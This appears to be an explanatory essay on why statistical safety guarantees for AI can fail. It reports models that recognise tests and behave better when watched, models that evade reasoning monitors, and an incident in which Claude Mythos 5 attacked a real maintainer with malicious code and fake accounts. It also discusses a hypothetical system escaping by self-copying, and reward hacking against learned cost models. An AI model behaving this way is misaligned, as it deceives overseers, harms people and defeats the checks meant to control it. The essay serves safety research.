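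An agent's own mistakes often change the states it encounters. Suppose a policy trained to copy an expert makes 1,000 moves per run, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error on each move in states the expert would visit. If that rate also held after a mistake, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per run. But a mistake can lead to states the expert never visited, where the error rate is no longer guaranteed. The chance that the policy has made a mistake by move t is at most t/10,000. Summed over the run, this gives an average of up to about 50 moves on which the policy may do anything.

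*Online training* reduces this problem by collecting new labels in the states that the model reaches. AISI notes that this gives only an average-case regret bound, so individual errors can still occur. With an average of 0.1 mistakes per run, as many as one run in ten could contain a mistake, and later labels cannot undo a fatal one.

Kosoy expects the change to be extreme for the systems she cares about most. She told Petillo that defending against dangerous AI would require systems with superhuman abilities in modelling and long-term planning, which are far outside the training distribution of a model that imitates people. Many situations such a system meets may have had essentially no chance of appearing in its training data, in which case no finite W exists.

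### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect whether it is being tested causes the same problem, even if the tasks look realistic. It may classify most of its deployment inputs as real use but none of its test inputs, and adding more test prompts of the same kind can't fix this.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz suspects that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground on alignment, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. His worry is reasonable, but the scores alone can't show whether the newer model behaves worse once deployed.

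The same doubt applied to the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. According to the news site Transformer, the testing organisation Apollo Research concluded that the model recognised tests too often for its low rates of misbehaviour to be substantial evidence for or against its alignment. OpenAI added in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

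The effect can be large, as a small experiment shows. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
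| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If a tester always included the line and measured a rate of 7% over 10,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality would put Fable 5.2's rate below 8.2% with 95% confidence. That bound would be correct for prompts with the line, but the rate without it is 34%, about four times the bound. The 7% and 34% figures come from a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls the work, which was done in a couple of days, very tentative. The rate in real use may also differ from 34%, since the model could have suspected a test without being told.

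Anthropic's audits suggest that the problem isn't confined to one trap. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness. A score that high means the model's internal activity linked its belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice. The share for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

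Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds no misbehaviour, but in 430 of them the model's belief that it was in a test affected what it did. If we don't know what it would have done without that belief, we have to allow for misbehaviour in all 430, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.3% to about 47%. The true effect may be far smaller, but someone has to measure it before the 0.3% limit can count as a guarantee.

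AISI faced the opposite problem in July 2026, when a test affected real people. Its *Incident Report* describes a routine cybersecurity evaluation, run with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

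In an October 2026 study, AISI replayed the scenario to find out why. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So mistaking the target for part of a simulation doesn't seem to fully explain its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so the lower rate could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. A bound computed from the replays would hold in any of these cases, but only for replays.

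Testers can avoid the problem by sampling from real use. If an operator picks completed tasks at random for review, the model can't behave differently on those tasks, because the operator picks them after it has acted. The 3/n rule then applies to the tasks from that period. But any harm in the sample has already happened, and the reviewers must be able to recognise it even if the model tried to hide it.

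### When one error is enough

Some safety methods aim for a guarantee that covers all but a small fraction ε of cases. One example is *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover can then challenge an estimate, and the debate continues on smaller and smaller claims until it reaches one that a person can judge.

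According to AISI, results for these methods show that a property such as honesty holds in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. The proofs describe an *equilibrium*, a state in which neither system can do better by changing its strategy alone, so they apply only if training gets close enough to that state.

If ε is 0.001 and the system makes 10,000 decisions a day, the guarantee allows ten dishonest answers a day. That could be an excellent result for questions where people can correct a wrong answer later. But if one decision in a million could let the system copy itself to an outside computer, the system could fail on every one of those decisions and use only a thousandth of the permitted errors. The guarantee begins to limit these failures only when ε falls below one in a million, and keeping them to at most 1% of such decisions requires an ε below one in 100 million.

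A system that is dishonest only when that would gain it something permanent would have a very low error rate, because such opportunities are rare. If people can identify the critical decisions in advance, they can train and test on those alone, and ε then applies only to them. This doesn't help with opportunities that only the system recognises.

In its agenda, AISI asks whether developers could restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases, or let it abstain from risky ones while the overseer still learns from them. AISI also suggests applying something like online training to candidate actions before the system takes any of them. Two checks that each miss one bad action in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if they failed independently, but the second would add nothing if both missed the same actions.

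### Regret doesn't measure catastrophe

Even if the algorithm and the data satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the theorem may bound the wrong quantity. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that regret against the best possible policy can't distinguish a disappointing agent from a disastrous one, and proposes two other points of comparison.

The *baseline value* is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. It differs from the safe baseline policy in constrained MDPs, which is a policy for the agent itself. An agent that does worse than the baseline value is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic. For example, it may only have knocked over a vase.

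To measure how bad the harm is, they define an *orthogonal value*, the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, the states must be independent of the true reward function and follow the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

$$V\le\eta\,V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)\,V^{\varnothing},$$

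where V^⊥ is the orthogonal value and V^∅ the baseline value. At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better for people than an arbitrary one.

Suppose two warehouses buy the same cart. One has just opened and is badly organised, while the other has run well for years. Either warehouse would have a value of 0 if its parcels were in random places.

| | New warehouse | Well-run warehouse |
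|---|---|---|
| Best possible value | 100 | 100 |
| Baseline value (no cart) | 20 | 90 |
| Orthogonal value | 0 | 0 |
| Value with the cart | 40 | 40 |
| Regret | 60 | 60 |
| Change from baseline | +20 | −50 |
| Degree of catastrophe, η | none | 0.56 |

The regret is 60 in both warehouses, but the cart doubles the value of the new one and destroys more than half the value of the established one.

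Marklund and colleagues calculate an example in which the state moves around a 48-by-48 grid with one good spot and one bad spot. People have already brought the state near the good spot, and without an agent they keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from people moving the state closer. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path chosen without regard to the two spots is as likely to be near one as the other.

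Marklund and colleagues chose the orthogonal value over the worst possible value because the usual concern is an AI that causes harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, rather than one that aims to harm people. They illustrate the difference with the block-building game Minecraft. A very short program can fill a world of a billion cells with random blocks. The result will almost certainly contain neither the city that a player spent years building nor the city the player would most hate. The simplest distribution depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently strange language the ideal city could be the simplest state. They consider such languages pathological, but leave open whether there is a deeper reason that simple states are rarely desirable.

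Regret bounds can still rule out catastrophe if the baseline is known. In the well-run warehouse, a regret below 10 guarantees that the cart does at least as well as no cart, and a regret below 55 guarantees that its performance isn't 0.5-catastrophic. In the new warehouse, any regret below 80 means an improvement. Theorems that compare an agent with a mentor come closer to comparing it with the baseline directly. Marklund and colleagues point to a similar 2021 proposal by Kosoy, which uses the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a person.

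Their definition is also limited because V is an average over everything the designer is uncertain about. Suppose a cart has a 98% chance of running the established warehouse perfectly, for a value of 100, and a 2% chance of reducing the value to 0. The average is 98, which is above the baseline of 90, so the performance isn't catastrophic to any degree under this definition. A guarantee against catastrophe would also have to limit the probability of very bad outcomes, for example by showing that the chance of the value falling below 45 is at most one in a million.

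### Optimising a learned cost

Developers don't know the true value either, so they train and test against a learned substitute. High-confidence RLHF, for example, certifies the average score from a cost model. The more strongly training lowers that score, the less accurately it may measure real harm.

Suppose a cost model scores every response correctly, except that it gives the lowest cost of all to one harmful response in 10,000. A language model generates several responses and returns the one with the lowest predicted cost:

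| Responses to choose from | Chance that the chosen one is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

Reinforcement learning makes the responses with the best scores more likely, whether or not those scores are correct. A cost model that was 99.99% accurate on ordinary responses could therefore be wrong about almost every response the optimised model gives. The average predicted cost would still fall at every step, and testing on fresh prompts wouldn't reveal the problem if the same cost model did the scoring.

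The errors can also be systematic. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines reward models that learn from people who judge a state partly by what it will lead to. The standard learning method then recovers a mixture of each state's true reward and its long-term value. The paper proves that in a simple constructed example, the policy that maximises this mixture gets a true reward of −1, which the paper classes as severe misalignment. Severe misalignment can occur even when people confuse means and ends only slightly.

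Suppose the cart's deliveries earn an average true reward of 0.1 per move. People prefer recordings that end with the cart at its charger, because a charged cart can make more deliveries. From these preferences, the reward model learns to assign a reward of 0.2 to each move spent at the charger. A cart that optimises the learned reward parks at the charger and stays there. Its learned reward rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per move, while its true reward drops to 0.

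Marklund and colleagues cite a result by Fluri and colleagues, who showed that low training error in a reward model doesn't guarantee low regret for a policy optimised against it. Developers can collect new human judgments of the optimised model's responses and retrain the cost model on them. This corrects the errors exploited in the first round of training, but the next round can exploit those that remain. The final check therefore needs human judgments of the finished model's responses that weren't used in training.
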